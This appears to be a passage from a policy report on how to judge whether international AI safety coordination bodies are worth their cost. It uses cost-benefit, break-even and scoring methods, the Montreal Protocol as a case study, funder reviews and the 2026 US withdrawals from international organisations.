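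The comparison has its own bias, though. Members chose automated tests partly because new testers are likely to start with them. The eight-point estimate is too high if these tests were already improving faster than agent tests, but too low if testers also applied the guide to agents. The latter is quite likely, since the guide says many of its practices suit agent tests. The comparison does help assess whether NIST's draft was the cause instead. That draft also covers agents, so an improvement only in automated tests would make it a less likely cause.

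Drawing lots, as with the staff exchanges, would give a fairer comparison than any of these. If 40 testing firms applied for 20 places at a workshop on the guide, the Network could draw lots for the places and later compare the reports of firms that won one with the reports of firms that didn't. The effect would look smaller than it was if firms that attended passed on what they had learned. The result would also apply only to the workshop and to firms keen enough to apply. This method can't measure the effect of the Network itself, because nobody can decide by lot whether it exists.

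Comparisons with opposite biases can still narrow the range. Suppose members' results are reproducible 15 percentage points more often than those of similar non-members, and the evaluator believes selection exaggerates this gap. Comparing topics the guidance covers with those it omits gives a difference of five points, which is probably too small because the guidance also influenced the omitted topics. If the actual share is 55%, members would have reached between 40% and 50% without the body. With a best achievable share of 90%, the Oslo-Potsdam score is between 0.125 and 0.30, and the evaluator has evidence for both ends of that range.

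## Setting costs against gains

After estimating a body's effects, an evaluator has costs in dollars, some gains in working days, others in the share of reproducible tests, and perhaps an unmeasured reduction in the chance of disaster. Four methods can weigh these against each other, and they differ mainly in how they treat gains that have no price.

| Method | What it needs | When to choose it |
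|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | A price for every main cost and gain | Most effects have a market price or an accepted value |
| Cost-effectiveness analysis | Costs, and one agreed measure of the result | Members agree on the goal and want the cheapest way to reach it |
| Weighted scoring | Criteria, scores and weights | Members have to narrow a long list of options |
| Break-even analysis | Costs, the gains that have a price, and the size of the loss to avoid | One important gain has no reliable estimate |

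*The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's rules for appraising public spending, recommends cost-benefit analysis for comparing a shortlist of options. It allows cost-effectiveness analysis when the main benefits have no price, which is why officials usually appraise defence that way. AI safety has the same difficulty, since nobody can say how much one more joint test adds to a country's security.

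American guidance changed in 2025, so older handbooks may be out of date. In *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told federal agencies to return to the 1992 guidance on benefit-cost analysis of government programmes. The White House also withdrew the 2023 guidance on regulations and brought back the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. US membership of the Network is probably closer to a spending programme than a regulation, so the 1992 guidance fits better.

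### The Montreal Protocol, priced in full

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is an agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. For its tenth anniversary, Canada's environment ministry commissioned a cost-benefit analysis of the whole agreement. In *Avantages et coûts mondiaux du Protocole de Montréal*, Smith, Vodden and colleagues (1997) compared the period from 1987 to 2060 under the protocol with the same period without controls. They expected the ozone holes of the 1980s to have closed by 2060.

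| Item | Billions of 1997 US dollars |
|---|---|
| Less damage to fisheries | 238 |
| Less damage to crops | 191 |
| Less damage to building materials | 30 |
| **Total priced benefits** | **459** |
| Cost of replacing the chemicals | 235 |
| **Net benefit, before health** | **224** |

The protocol would also prevent about 333,500 deaths from skin cancer and 129 million cases of cataracts. Smith and colleagues left these out of the dollar totals because they and their advisers found no way to price illness that would work for every country.

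The study estimated the costs by multiplying the kilograms of each chemical that users would have to replace by the average cost of replacing a kilogram. For methyl bromide, a pesticide, the average was $4.40 in industrialised countries. The study lacked a good figure for developing countries, so it assumed half that amount.

The benefit estimates are much rougher. Smith and colleagues took American estimates of the benefits to the US and divided them by the US share of world production. The US caught 6% of the world's fish and stood to gain $14.3 billion, so they estimated the world's gain at $14.3 billion ÷ 0.06, or $238 billion. They warned that this figure was probably too high, because newer research had found less damage to plankton, which fish depend on.

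Without the benefit to fisheries, the priced benefits would total $221 billion, $14 billion less than the costs. But the protocol would still pay for itself if that benefit were 94% lower than estimated.

Smith and colleagues estimated the benefits at $230 billion to $918 billion. The low estimate is about $5 billion less than the costs. The avoided deaths alone would make up the difference if each had a present value of about $16,000, equivalent to about $180,000 for a death avoided 50 years later. Few governments would value a life at less than that, so the protocol's benefits still exceed its costs.

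The discounting needs more caution. *Discounting* gives less weight to money that arrives later, because people generally prefer benefits sooner. Smith and colleagues used a rate of 5% a year and wrote that a lower rate would increase the net benefit. Their tables show the opposite, with a net benefit of $176 billion at 3% and $280 billion at 7%. Since ozone damage would have grown over time, a higher rate should reduce the benefits sharply, but in the tables it barely reduces them. This is another reason to treat the benefits as an indication of scale.

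### Why it was possible there

Smith and colleagues could count kilograms of known chemicals, and industry had ten years' experience of replacing them. There were accepted scientific estimates of how much extra skin cancer a given increase in ultraviolet light would cause. Fish, crops and plastics had market prices, and past growth in use of the chemicals gave a starting point for estimating what would have happened without controls.

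That last estimate is uncertain because Smith and colleagues assumed that nobody would have controlled the chemicals without the protocol. Some countries might have acted on their own, in which case the estimate overstates both the costs and the benefits of the protocol.

The analysis also left out the chemicals' warming effect on the climate, which Smith and colleagues could not price. *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* later found that the protocol had already done far more for the climate than meeting the first target of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would. Some costs were lower than people had feared. Environment Canada's summary of the study, *Le bon choix au bon moment* (1997), reported that replacing the chemicals in aerosol cans had cut the cost of propellant ingredients by up to 80%.

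A network of AI institutes has hardly any of these advantages. It can put a price on staff time and avoided duplication, but there is no accepted way to estimate how many AI incidents another joint test would prevent, so a full cost-benefit analysis would have to make up its own estimate.

### What one result costs

Cost-effectiveness analysis does not require putting a monetary value on the result. In 2024, CSIS urged the Network's members to work out which kinds of cooperation offered the best return on investment. This method suits that question if the members can agree on how to measure results.

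Suppose the hypothetical network costs $4.8 million a year and raises the share of reproducible test results by 15 percentage points, or $320,000 per point. A few bilateral agreements would cost $1.3 million and raise it by five points, or $260,000 per point. The agreements cost less per point but achieve only a third as much. The members have to decide whether the network's additional ten points are worth another $3.5 million, or $350,000 each.

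The method leaves out everything outside the chosen measure. If the network also builds contacts that would help in a crisis, the cost per point does not reflect them. A body can also improve its figure by doing more of whatever the evaluator counts, such as repeating easy tests whose results were always likely to agree.

### How a weight can reverse the result

Weighted scoring can include several kinds of gain. Members score each option from 0 to 10 on several criteria, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. The table uses assumed scores to compare the invented network with spending the same money at home.

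| Criterion | Network | Spending at home |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of tests | 5 | 8 |
| Speed | 4 | 8 |
| Trust between members | 9 | 2 |
| **Total with 30% of the weight on trust** | **5.85** | **6.20** |
| **Total with 40% of the weight on trust** | **6.30** | **5.60** |

The other two criteria share the remaining weight equally. Home spending scores higher when trust has 30% of the weight, and the network scores higher when trust has 40%, with the change at one third. The result changes without any new information about either option, so a member that already prefers one can easily find a weight that supports it.

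The UK government advises against simple weighting and scoring, but allows a stricter version, *multi-criteria decision analysis*, for narrowing a long list of options with an expert guiding the discussion. It uses *swing weighting*, in which members weigh the actual difference between the options on each criterion instead of how important the criterion sounds. The expert might ask whether they would rather have partners grant ten of 20 requests for unpublished material instead of five, or get every test result a month sooner. If all the options would build about the same amount of trust, trust should get little weight, however much the members value it.

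Even with carefully chosen weights, a score can't show whether the best option is worth its cost. At most, it shows which option the members prefer. If members use scores, they should agree on the weights before seeing the scores and publish the weights at which a different option would rank first.

### How much safer would the network have to make its members?

Break-even analysis subtracts the gains that can be priced from the costs. The remainder is how large the unpriced gains must be to break even, and the evaluator judges whether gains that large are likely. The UK government calls this break-even amount a *switching value* and suggests using one for benefits that officials cannot price.

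The invented network's ledger comes to $4.8 million a year, and its members avoid $3.0 million of duplicated work. The gains assumed earlier were larger, at £5 million or about $6.5 million, but nobody has itemised the other $3.5 million, so the calculation leaves it out. To cover the remaining $1.8 million of its costs, the network needs some other gain, such as a lower chance of a serious AI incident. If an incident would cost the members $10 billion, the calculation is:

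*required cut in yearly probability = (costs − priced gains) ÷ loss from one incident*

*= ($4.8 million − $3.0 million) ÷ $10 billion = 0.00018*

The network would therefore have to reduce the yearly probability by 0.018 percentage points, which means preventing an average of one such incident about every 5,600 years.

How hard it is for the network to break even depends on how likely an incident would be without it. If the chance is 1% a year, the network has to remove 1.8% of the risk. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it has to remove 18%. If it is 1 in 10,000, even preventing every incident would not be enough.

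The $10 billion loss is an assumption. The WannaCry attack cost the UK's health service far less, £92 million (about $120 million). For a loss of that size, the network would need to cut the yearly probability by 1.5 percentage points.

The missing $1.8 million gain could come from saved working time as well as from a prevented disaster. It amounts to $40,000 for each of the 45 pairs of institutes, or 44 working days a year at the ledger's rate. Two institutes that work closely might save each other that much time, but most pairs probably would not, so everyday contacts alone are unlikely to close the gap.

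The gap is also spread unevenly across the members. If they split the bill equally, each pays $480,000. The six that would have built the shared evaluation themselves save $500,000 each, for a net gain of $20,000 each, while the other four lose $1.92 million in total. Those four have a reason to stay only if they believe the body lowers risk or get real use from the evaluation.

### Pricing scarce experts on both sides

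These figures value people's time at what the institutes pay for it. If experts are so scarce that a day of their work is worth three times what they are paid for it, the evaluator should use that higher value as the shadow price. The simplest approach is to apply it to everyone included in the figures, which assumes that the liaison officers and secretariat could be testing models instead.

The network's 21.8 staff-years then cost $13.1 million instead of $4.4 million. Travel and computing add $440,000, for a total of $13.5 million. The 15 staff-years that members save by avoiding duplication are also worth three times as much, or $9.0 million. The gap is $4.5 million, so the required cut is 0.045 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,200.

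| How the evaluator prices staff time | Costs | Savings | Gap | Required cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At salary | $4.8m | $3.0m | $1.8m | 1 in 5,600 |
| Everyone at three times salary | $13.5m | $9.0m | $4.5m | 1 in 2,200 |
| Costs at three times salary, savings at salary | $13.5m | $3.0m | $10.5m | 1 in 950 |
| Only specialists at three times salary | $7.5m | $9.0m | None | None |

The third row is mistaken because it values an evaluator's day at $2,727 when the network uses it but at $909 when the network saves it, which more than doubles the gap. The earlier estimate that the network's net gain disappears at 2.25 times salary has the same weakness, because it raised the price of experts' time without changing the gains. It would be right only if none of the gains came from saving experts' time.

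The last row may be the most realistic, because liaison officers and secretariat staff often have administrative skills and a government could replace them at their normal salaries. If only the 6.8 staff-years of experts and evaluators are scarce, and all the saved time belongs to people like them, the network saves more than it costs once their time is worth about 2.1 times their salary. At three times their salary, it saves $1.5 million more than it costs, even if it prevents no incidents.

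The evaluator therefore needs to find out which staff could be testing models instead. A liaison officer who used to run tests counts as a specialist, but one who came from the foreign ministry probably doesn't.

### Can any body pass this test?

Almost any body can pass a break-even test if the assumed loss is large enough. If an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion, the network would have to cut the yearly probability of one by only 1 in 5.6 million to justify spending $1.8 million a year. Another project with the same budget could pass just as easily, even if it did nothing for safety, because nobody can measure such a small change in risk or disprove a claim to have achieved it.

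Comparing the network with the best other use of the money removes most of this advantage. Suppose spending the $4.8 million on testing at home would cut the yearly probability by 0.05 percentage points. Against a $10 billion loss, that cut is worth $5 million. The network already saves $3.0 million, so to match home testing it must also reduce risk by $2 million a year, or 0.02 points. If the assumed loss is $100 billion, home testing is worth $50 million and the network needs a cut of 0.047 points. A larger loss makes both options more valuable, so the size of the disaster alone no longer justifies choosing the network.

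The evaluator should also require a stated path from the body to the lower risk. For the invented network, it might look like this:

- There is a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion incident.
- In 30% of cases, a test could reveal the danger beforehand.
- In 5% of those, an institute runs the right test only because of the network.
- In half of those, a company or government acts on the result in time.

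Multiplying these gives a cut of 0.0075 percentage points, or about 1 in 13,000, which is less than half of what the network needs. The network would break even if the 5% were 12%. These are still guesses, but people can argue about them and look for evidence. For example, the evaluator could check how many past incidents a test might have caught. The dinner's organisers would struggle to write down any path.

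The network may also raise the yearly probability, for example by making legislators feel safe enough to drop a stronger law. An evaluation that counts only helpful effects would miss this risk. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the network cuts the probability by 0.04 percentage points and a 30% chance that it raises it by 0.03 points. The expected cut is 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.019 points, just enough to break even. If the chance of harm is 40%, the expected cut falls to 0.012 points and the network no longer breaks even.

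### Very unlikely, very large losses

A 1% yearly chance of losing $10 billion has an expected cost of $100 million a year, although in most years the cost is zero. A range covering 90% of possible years would therefore include only zero. This is an extreme case, but the UK government warns that the usual ranges often fail to capture rare disasters. The evaluator should report rare disasters separately.

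Expected cost is much less useful when nobody can estimate the probability. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of an AI disaster costing $100 trillion at 1 in 100,000, and another puts it at 1 in 10 million. If the network removes 1% of that risk, it is worth $10 million a year by the first estimate and $100,000 by the second. The record of past incidents is far too short to show which estimate is closer.

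Ignoring the worst cases for that reason would be wrong. Smith and colleagues used an American model that counted ozone loss only up to 50%, although they thought that without controls the layer might have become too thin to recover. Leaving such an outcome out of a calculation amounts to assuming it is impossible.

A sensible compromise is to calculate the result with and without the extreme case. If the network's benefits exceed its costs even without that case, the experts' disagreement doesn't change the result. If the benefits exceed the costs only when the case is included, the members are in effect buying insurance and should know that before they pay. They may still choose to join, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim, because one very large loss can be harder to recover from than many small ones.

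### Paying to keep an option open

A body can also be worth keeping for its *option value*, because members may need it later and could not rebuild it quickly. Suppose the members could either close the network or keep a small version going for two years at $1 million a year. There is a 30% chance that by then they will urgently need joint testing. If they do, and they have closed the network, rebuilding it will cost $2.6 million and the delay another $10 million.

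Keeping the small version costs $2 million and saves an expected $3.8 million (0.3 × $12.6 million). It is worth keeping as long as the chance of needing it is above 16%. These figures ignore discounting, which would make little difference over two years.

An option has value only if the members would act on what they learn. If they would keep the small version going whatever happened, they should judge it on its ordinary costs and gains. Flexibility can also be a reason not to build too much, because a network that borrows staff for two years is easier to close than one with permanent posts and a headquarters.

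The UK government recommends this kind of analysis, which it calls *real options analysis*, for projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse, but warns that the probabilities can make the results look more accurate than they are. In this example, the 16% threshold is more useful than the $3.8 million, because members can discuss whether the chance is above or below 16% without agreeing on an exact probability.

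Waiting can also do harm. Smith and colleagues estimated that starting the Montreal Protocol 20 years later would have caused between 70,000 and 198,000 more deaths from skin cancer by 2060. Governments could have used that time to learn more about the ozone layer but could not have undone the damage.

### Reporting a range

The figure of 1 in 5,600 depends heavily on the assumptions, so this table shows the required yearly cut for three gaps and three sizes of loss.

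| Gap to close | $1bn loss | $10bn loss | $100bn loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.8m: the main estimate | 1 in 560 | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 56,000 |
| $3.3m: only three members would have built the evaluation | 1 in 300 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| $4.5m: all staff time at three times salary | 1 in 220 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 22,000 |

The size of the loss can change the answer by a factor of 100, compared with 2.5 for the size of the gap. An evaluator with a week left should therefore spend it studying the likely damage from an incident and how it could be prevented.

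The table's figures apply if the network lowers the risk from its first year. If it runs for ten years but has no effect for the first five, the required annual cut in risk over the last five years rises from 1 in 5,600 to about 1 in 2,500, using the British discount rate of 3.5% from February 2026.

The UK government also requires officials to correct for *optimism bias*, the tendency to expect lower costs and larger benefits than a project turns out to have. The correction should be based on the record of similar projects, but AI networks have hardly any record. As an illustration, raising the costs by 10% and reducing the savings by 20% widens the gap from $1.8 million to $2.9 million. Costs can also turn out lower than expected, as they did under the Montreal Protocol, so the evaluator should show the results with and without the correction.

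A ratio of benefits to costs is a poor substitute for the range. The network's gains that have been given a monetary value are only 63% of its costs, but that may not be enough reason to close it. The UK government tells officials not to reject a project just because its ratio is below a fixed threshold, since benefits without a monetary value may be large, though it wants close scrutiny of projects with low ratios.

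The result may be most useful as a break-even point. On the path described above, the network cuts the yearly probability of a serious incident by about 1 in 13,000, so it covers its costs if such an incident would cost its members at least $24 billion. A minister who doubts the 1 in 13,000 can change any step in the path and recalculate the break-even point.

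## How such bodies are reviewed, and what is decided afterwards

A break-even estimate is useful only if someone considers it when deciding whether to keep funding a body. Most formal reviews of international bodies come from the governments that fund them or from their own members. Reviewers usually find it easier to judge how well a body is run than what it has achieved. Governments also sometimes act for reasons that no published review has examined.

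### Reviews by funders

Donor governments often have the same questions about an organisation, so since 2002 some of them have assessed organisations jointly through the Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN). Its assessors read documents, survey partners and interview staff. In the framework that MOPAN introduced around 2015, eight of the twelve indicators covered management and four covered results. MOPAN judges results mostly from existing evaluations, so it is likely to miss a gain that nobody has evaluated, such as greater trust between officials. After an assessment, each government decides for itself what to fund.

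The UK tied its own review more closely to funding. In 2011 its aid department scored 43 organisations on how much they contributed to British aid objectives and how well they were run. It rated nine as very good value for money, 16 as good, nine as adequate and nine as poor. The UK stopped core funding for four of the nine poor performers, including the International Labour Organization (ILO), and told four others to improve urgently. The ninth was already merging into a new UN agency.

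Scoring let officials include gains that have no price, but the result depended on whose objectives they used. The ILO mainly produces labour standards, and an aid department may see only part of their value. The UK remained a member. A second British review, in 2016, assessed 38 organisations on the same two broad questions.

### A review of procedures

In 2010 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change faced criticism because one of its reports had wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The UN Secretary-General and the panel's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the panel worked.

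The Council's committee reported in less than six months. It found that the assessment process had succeeded overall, but that the panel needed stronger management. It recommended an executive committee, a conflict-of-interest policy, shorter terms for the panel's leaders and stronger checks that authors had addressed reviewers' comments. Governments approved an executive committee and a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011.

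The committee did not recheck the climate science or put a value on the reports. This kept the review manageable and produced advice governments could act on, but the review could not show whether the reports were worth their cost. The UN Panel on AI would benefit from a similar review, since it works faster than the climate panel and has fewer layers of checking.

### What American officials were supposed to check

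The US gave about $19.5 billion to 189 international organisations and similar bodies in the 2024 financial year, according to *Best Practices for Oversight of International Organizations* (2026), a brief by the State Department's inspector general. USAID, the aid agency whose work the State Department has since taken over, was supposed to review each organisation before funding it and update the review every five years. The reviews covered past performance, audits, accounts and rules against fraud. In 2024, USAID's inspector general found that the agency had not done these reviews on time for more than 70% of organisations.

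Inspectors also found that six of eight State Department bureaus had failed to set proper objectives or assess risks before making voluntary contributions. Without proper objectives, later reviewers cannot easily tell whether a contribution worked.

Most of these checks test whether an organisation can manage money. They would reveal little about the Network, because its members mainly contribute staff time. They might not even apply to it, because US law defines an international organisation partly as one that the US takes part in under a treaty or an act of Congress, and the Network was founded on a statement of intent.

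### How the US chose 66 bodies to leave

President Trump ordered a much broader review on 4 February 2025. *Executive Order 14199* (Federal Register, 2025) gave the Secretary of State 180 days, until 3 August, to review every intergovernmental organisation that the US belonged to and supported, and to determine whether each was contrary to American interests and whether it could be reformed.

On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the US government to withdraw from 66 bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), stated that remaining in them was contrary to US interests. It gave no separate reason for any of them and did not mention whether any could be reformed.

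The State Department described its criteria more fully in a statement carried by the news site NOTUS, calling the bodies redundant, mismanaged, unnecessary, wasteful, poorly run, captured by opposing interests, or a threat to American sovereignty and prosperity. Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained of "overlapping mandates, duplicative actions, ineffective outputs", according to Fox News' *State Department declares international bureaucracies no longer get blank checks from US*.

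An outsider could test some of these claims, for example by comparing two bodies' users and products to see whether one was redundant. But the State Department joined its criteria with "or", so nobody outside the government can tell which criteria applied to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and which to the International Cotton Advisory Committee.

The Secretary of State's assessment might answer that question, but a week after the announcement the assessment was not yet public, according to Kauffmann (2026) in *The United States' withdrawal from international organizations*. In May the State Department's inspector general described the wider review as still under way. Unless the government publishes its findings, the withdrawals are evidence of what it wanted but not of how well any of the 66 bodies performed.

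The list includes no AI coordination bodies, but it does include the climate panel, which is the usual model for the UN Panel, and the Chief Executives Board, one of the five UN groups whose coordination work involves digital technology.

### How much the withdrawals saved

The withdrawals probably saved the US little money directly. According to the Center for Global Development's *The US Is Staying in Most International Organizations, but Slashing Support*, the US had left 22 of the 160 organisations that it reported funding in 2023, and these 22 had received 4% of the money. Without the World Health Organization and UNESCO, which the US had decided to leave earlier, the share was below 1%.

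About two-thirds of the 66 did not appear in the 2023 figures. The US may have paid for some of them through the UN's general budget, so the true saving could be larger. The figures also leave out the time of American officials who attended the meetings.

The US made much deeper cuts at organisations it did not leave. Its funding commitments to ten of the largest recipients fell from about $11.1 billion in 2023 to $4.3 billion in 2025. The OECD was not on the list of 66 either, but *The Trump Administration Signals Major Reevaluation of U.S. Engagement with International Organizations* (Cogan, 2025) reports that the president's budget request for 2026 contained no money for its dues. In January 2026 Congress seemed likely to provide considerably more for international organisations than the president had requested, a dispute that a count of memberships would not show.

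### What critics replied

Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, called the withdrawal "a colossal own goal" that would make the US less secure and less prosperous, according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026). He may be right, but he has a stake in the decision because he leads one of the bodies the US is leaving.

An article in Lawfare argued that the withdrawals mark the US as an unreliable partner. It pointed to the internet, where American leadership helped countries agree on a common system of website addresses. It also acknowledged that nobody can really know how the internet would have developed without that leadership. Critics of a withdrawal therefore have the same difficulty as its supporters in establishing what would have happened otherwise.

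Republican politicians had accused the UN Population Fund, one of the bodies on the list, of taking part in coercive abortion practices. PBS's *U.S. will leave 66 international organizations* notes that a State Department review in 2022 found no evidence for this. The government may have had other reasons for leaving the fund, but it did not give them in the memorandum.

Other observers doubted that performance was the main issue. Devex's *Making sense of the US withdrawal from 66 international organizations* suggested that the decision was perhaps as much about sending a signal to Trump's supporters. Brian Greenhill, a political scientist interviewed in Clary's *Trump plans to pull the U.S. out of dozens of organizations* (2026), cited research showing that powerful countries have long used withdrawal, or the threat of it, to gain leverage. A better evaluation may therefore not persuade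 a government to stay, so a body's members should ask any government that threatens to leave what would change its mind.

Kauffmann's criticism is more useful to an evaluator because she accepts part of the American case. She agrees that governments have created too many forums with overlapping mandates, that countries struggle to staff them all, and that consensus often leads to deadlock or weak texts. She objects to a large country picking only the parts of the system that suit it, because others may do the same. She proposes putting more effort into evaluating and carrying out existing rules than into writing new ones.

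### When only tangible benefits count

The US gave a clearer reason in September 2026, when it left the Group of States against Corruption, a European body that monitors whether members meet anti-corruption standards. The State Department said that taking part "does not provide tangible benefits to US national security", according to Gulf News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*. The department preferred visa restrictions, sanctions and targeted aid. The Council of Europe, which set up the group, replied that the US had been a valuable contributor to the exchange of experience and good practice.

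Both statements could be true. A test that counts only tangible benefits excludes process benefits, however large. The Network would be vulnerable to such a test because its clearest gains so far are better methods, contacts and a shared vocabulary. Members can reduce this risk by recording the practical effects of those gains, such as how many days an institute saved by trusting another's results.

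### Reviewing an AI body

It is not clear that anyone has independently evaluated the Network, the AI summits or the Global Partnership on AI. CSIS examined the Network in detail before its members first met, so it could only make recommendations.

The UN Panel and the UN Dialogue both came out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that governments adopted in 2024. The General Assembly will review the Compact in September 2027 and may then decide whether the two bodies continue under their current terms. However, governments could discuss the Compact as a whole and barely look at either body.

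A serious review would cover how the Panel's reports were used and checked, what they cost, and whether the Dialogue had brought governments' views closer together. It would also be useful to check whether travel support brought in countries that would otherwise have stayed away.

The reviewers could also map the overlap between UN bodies. In December 2024, the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions called for a full map of the UN's digital coordination groups, including any gaps, before the UN expanded its new technology office.

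Reviewers should also judge the Dialogue by what governments asked it to do, which became less ambitious during the negotiations. According to CADE, the third revision of the Dialogue's founding text, in June 2025, referred to a General Assembly resolution on AI governance. The fourth, in July, replaced this with a negotiated declaration. In the final version, the co-chairs only have to hold consultations on "common understandings". It would be unfair to fault the Dialogue for not producing an agreement that governments had removed from its mandate, though reviewers could question the mandate itself.

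The timetable is tight. The second Dialogue takes place on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation notes that the co-chairs' common understandings will feed into the September review. Without other evidence, governments would rely heavily on the co-chairs' own account of the meeting. The climate panel's reviewers needed almost six months, so an independent team would have to start by about March to finish by September. It could examine the Panel's procedures in that time, but it would be too early to judge how much difference the first full report had made.

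### Continue, redesign, merge or close

A review usually leaves members with four choices.

| Decision | Findings that would support it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Members use the products and could not get them more cheaply elsewhere | Most organisations in the UK's 2011 review |
| Change the design | The work is useful, but slow, expensive or prone to error | The climate panel after 2010 |
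| Merge | Another body has similar members and could do the same work | The Global Partnership on AI and the OECD |
| Close | Members do not use the products and are unlikely to need the body later | The 50 or more bodies that UN members discontinued in about a decade |

The Global Partnership on AI was a natural candidate to merge with the OECD's AI work. Fifteen members launched it in June 2020, and the OECD hosted its secretariat from the start, so many governments were sending people to two sets of AI meetings supported by the same organisation. In July 2024, the two agreed to combine their work in a single partnership of 44 countries, including some outside the OECD.

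The overlap made the merger sensible, but it does not show that the merger saved money or improved the work. To find out, an evaluator would need to know what both bodies cost before 2024, and should also check which of the Partnership's projects survived and whether members outside the OECD kept their influence.

A merger may also save less than governments expect. If the invented network joined a larger organisation, its members would still need liaison staff, experts and joint tests. Cutting central staff would save at most the $1 million spent on the secretariat, or 21% of the $4.8 million total. If the new host needed two people to do the secretariat's work, the saving would fall to $600,000.

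Closing a body can be hard because members can lose interest and leave it running. The political scientist Julia Gray found in 2018 that about 52% of the international economic organisations she studied were active and 10% were effectively dead. The other 38% were what she called zombies, which still operated but made little progress towards their goals. She also found that organisations were more likely to stay active if they could attract good staff and had some freedom to act.

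AI bodies may not follow the same pattern, since most are only a few years old and do different work, but members should still watch for it. If the invented network's experts stopped meeting and its joint tests ended, while the secretariat and liaison staff stayed, it would still cost $3.0 million a year. Members would lose nearly all of the benefits and save only 38% of the cost.

The network's members could agree on warning signs in advance. For example, they might require a review if two years passed without at least three members changing a test because of the network's work. Counting meetings would not help, because a body can keep meeting long after it has stopped achieving much.

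### Who should be able to join?

CSIS gave several arguments for opening the Network to more members: developing countries might notice overlooked risks, AI risks cross borders, a wider group could build broader agreement on the science, and more institutes could share the cost of research.

Its main argument against wider membership was that a small group can act quickly and agree more easily. Another was the cost of helping less expert members, which is why it proposed a minimum level of expertise. Countries that fell short might take part through partnerships with bodies such as the OECD or the G20.

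Admitting an applicant as a partner can be worthwhile even when full membership would not be. In the earlier invented example, an eleventh institute would bring the network £200,000 a year in gains but cost it £250,000. Suppose that, as a partner without a vote, it would bring £170,000 but cost only £150,000 because it could not slow down decisions. The network would then gain £20,000 a year instead of losing £50,000.

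However, a membership test may exclude the countries with the weakest institutes, which might benefit most from joining, and a stolen AI model may end up wherever security is worst. The test is better suited to a body that exchanges methods than to one that tries to raise minimum standards everywhere.

### Meetings, projects and leaders

Holding a meeting alongside a conference that members already attend saves travel costs. The UN does this with the Dialogue, which took place alongside ITU's AI for Good summit in 2026 and will accompany a forum on science and technology in 2027. Suppose 30 of the 40 people travelling to one of the invented network's meetings would be at the conference anyway. At $3,000 a trip, the network would save $90,000 a year, or just under 2% of its costs.

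That is too little to justify letting the host conference distract from the work. CSIS noticed in 2024 that the AI summits were moving away from safety and towards innovation, and safety was only one of five topics planned for Paris. It still recommended that the Network use the summits, because they offered a large audience and a chance to present safety as a way to build trust in AI. A summit therefore seems a good place to announce results, but the technical work may need a quieter meeting.

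Opt-in projects could save more. In the invented network, each of the ten members spends about $100,000 of staff time on the joint test. If only the six that wanted the evaluation took part, the other four would save $400,000 in total. However, only 15 pairs of institutes could then compare results, down from 45. Experiments should therefore be optional, but all members should run a few basic tests together.

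The members also have to decide who leads. CSIS warned that sharing responsibility equally could add unnecessary costs, and that giving every member its own project could take up the Network's time and weaken its focus. It preferred to give more influence to the institutes that contributed more, which rewards effort and discourages members from leaving the work to others.

It would also have favoured the US and UK, as CSIS acknowledged. Smaller members might see little reason to stay in a network whose methods mostly suited the largest members. Rotating the leadership is fairer, but CSIS thought it could be ineffective and would favour whichever country held the post. Choosing a leader for each task avoids some of these problems. For example, Singapore led the multilingual tests and the UK led the cybersecurity tests. Each task should also have a deputy from another institute, so that the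 work can continue if the leader's government changes its mind.

### An expiry date

An expiry date forces members to decide whether to continue. Without one, a body usually survives until someone makes the effort to close it.

The UN's budget advisers applied similar reasoning to posts and offices. Officials had requested two years of funding for an economist to support the working group on data governance, but the advisers recommended one year because the group's report was due by 2027. They also wanted the General Assembly to reassess the technology office's structure and resources after an initial phase.

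Renewing a body costs much less than running an idle one for a year. If each of the invented network's ten members spent ten working days negotiating a renewal, the total cost would be about $91,000, while an idle network costs $3.0 million a year. The expiry date would therefore save money on average if it had more than about a 3% chance of preventing one idle year.

An expiry date can also do damage, because good staff may leave as it approaches and members may avoid projects that would run past it. If the date comes too early, members may close a body before it has recovered its set-up costs. In the earlier example, a body that produced one agreement a year needed five years to break even, so a three-year limit would have been too short.

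A reasonable compromise for the invented network would be a review after three years and an expiry date after six. Members should also decide at the start how many votes a renewal needs. If it needs all ten, a single government can close the network even if the other nine are willing to keep paying for it.
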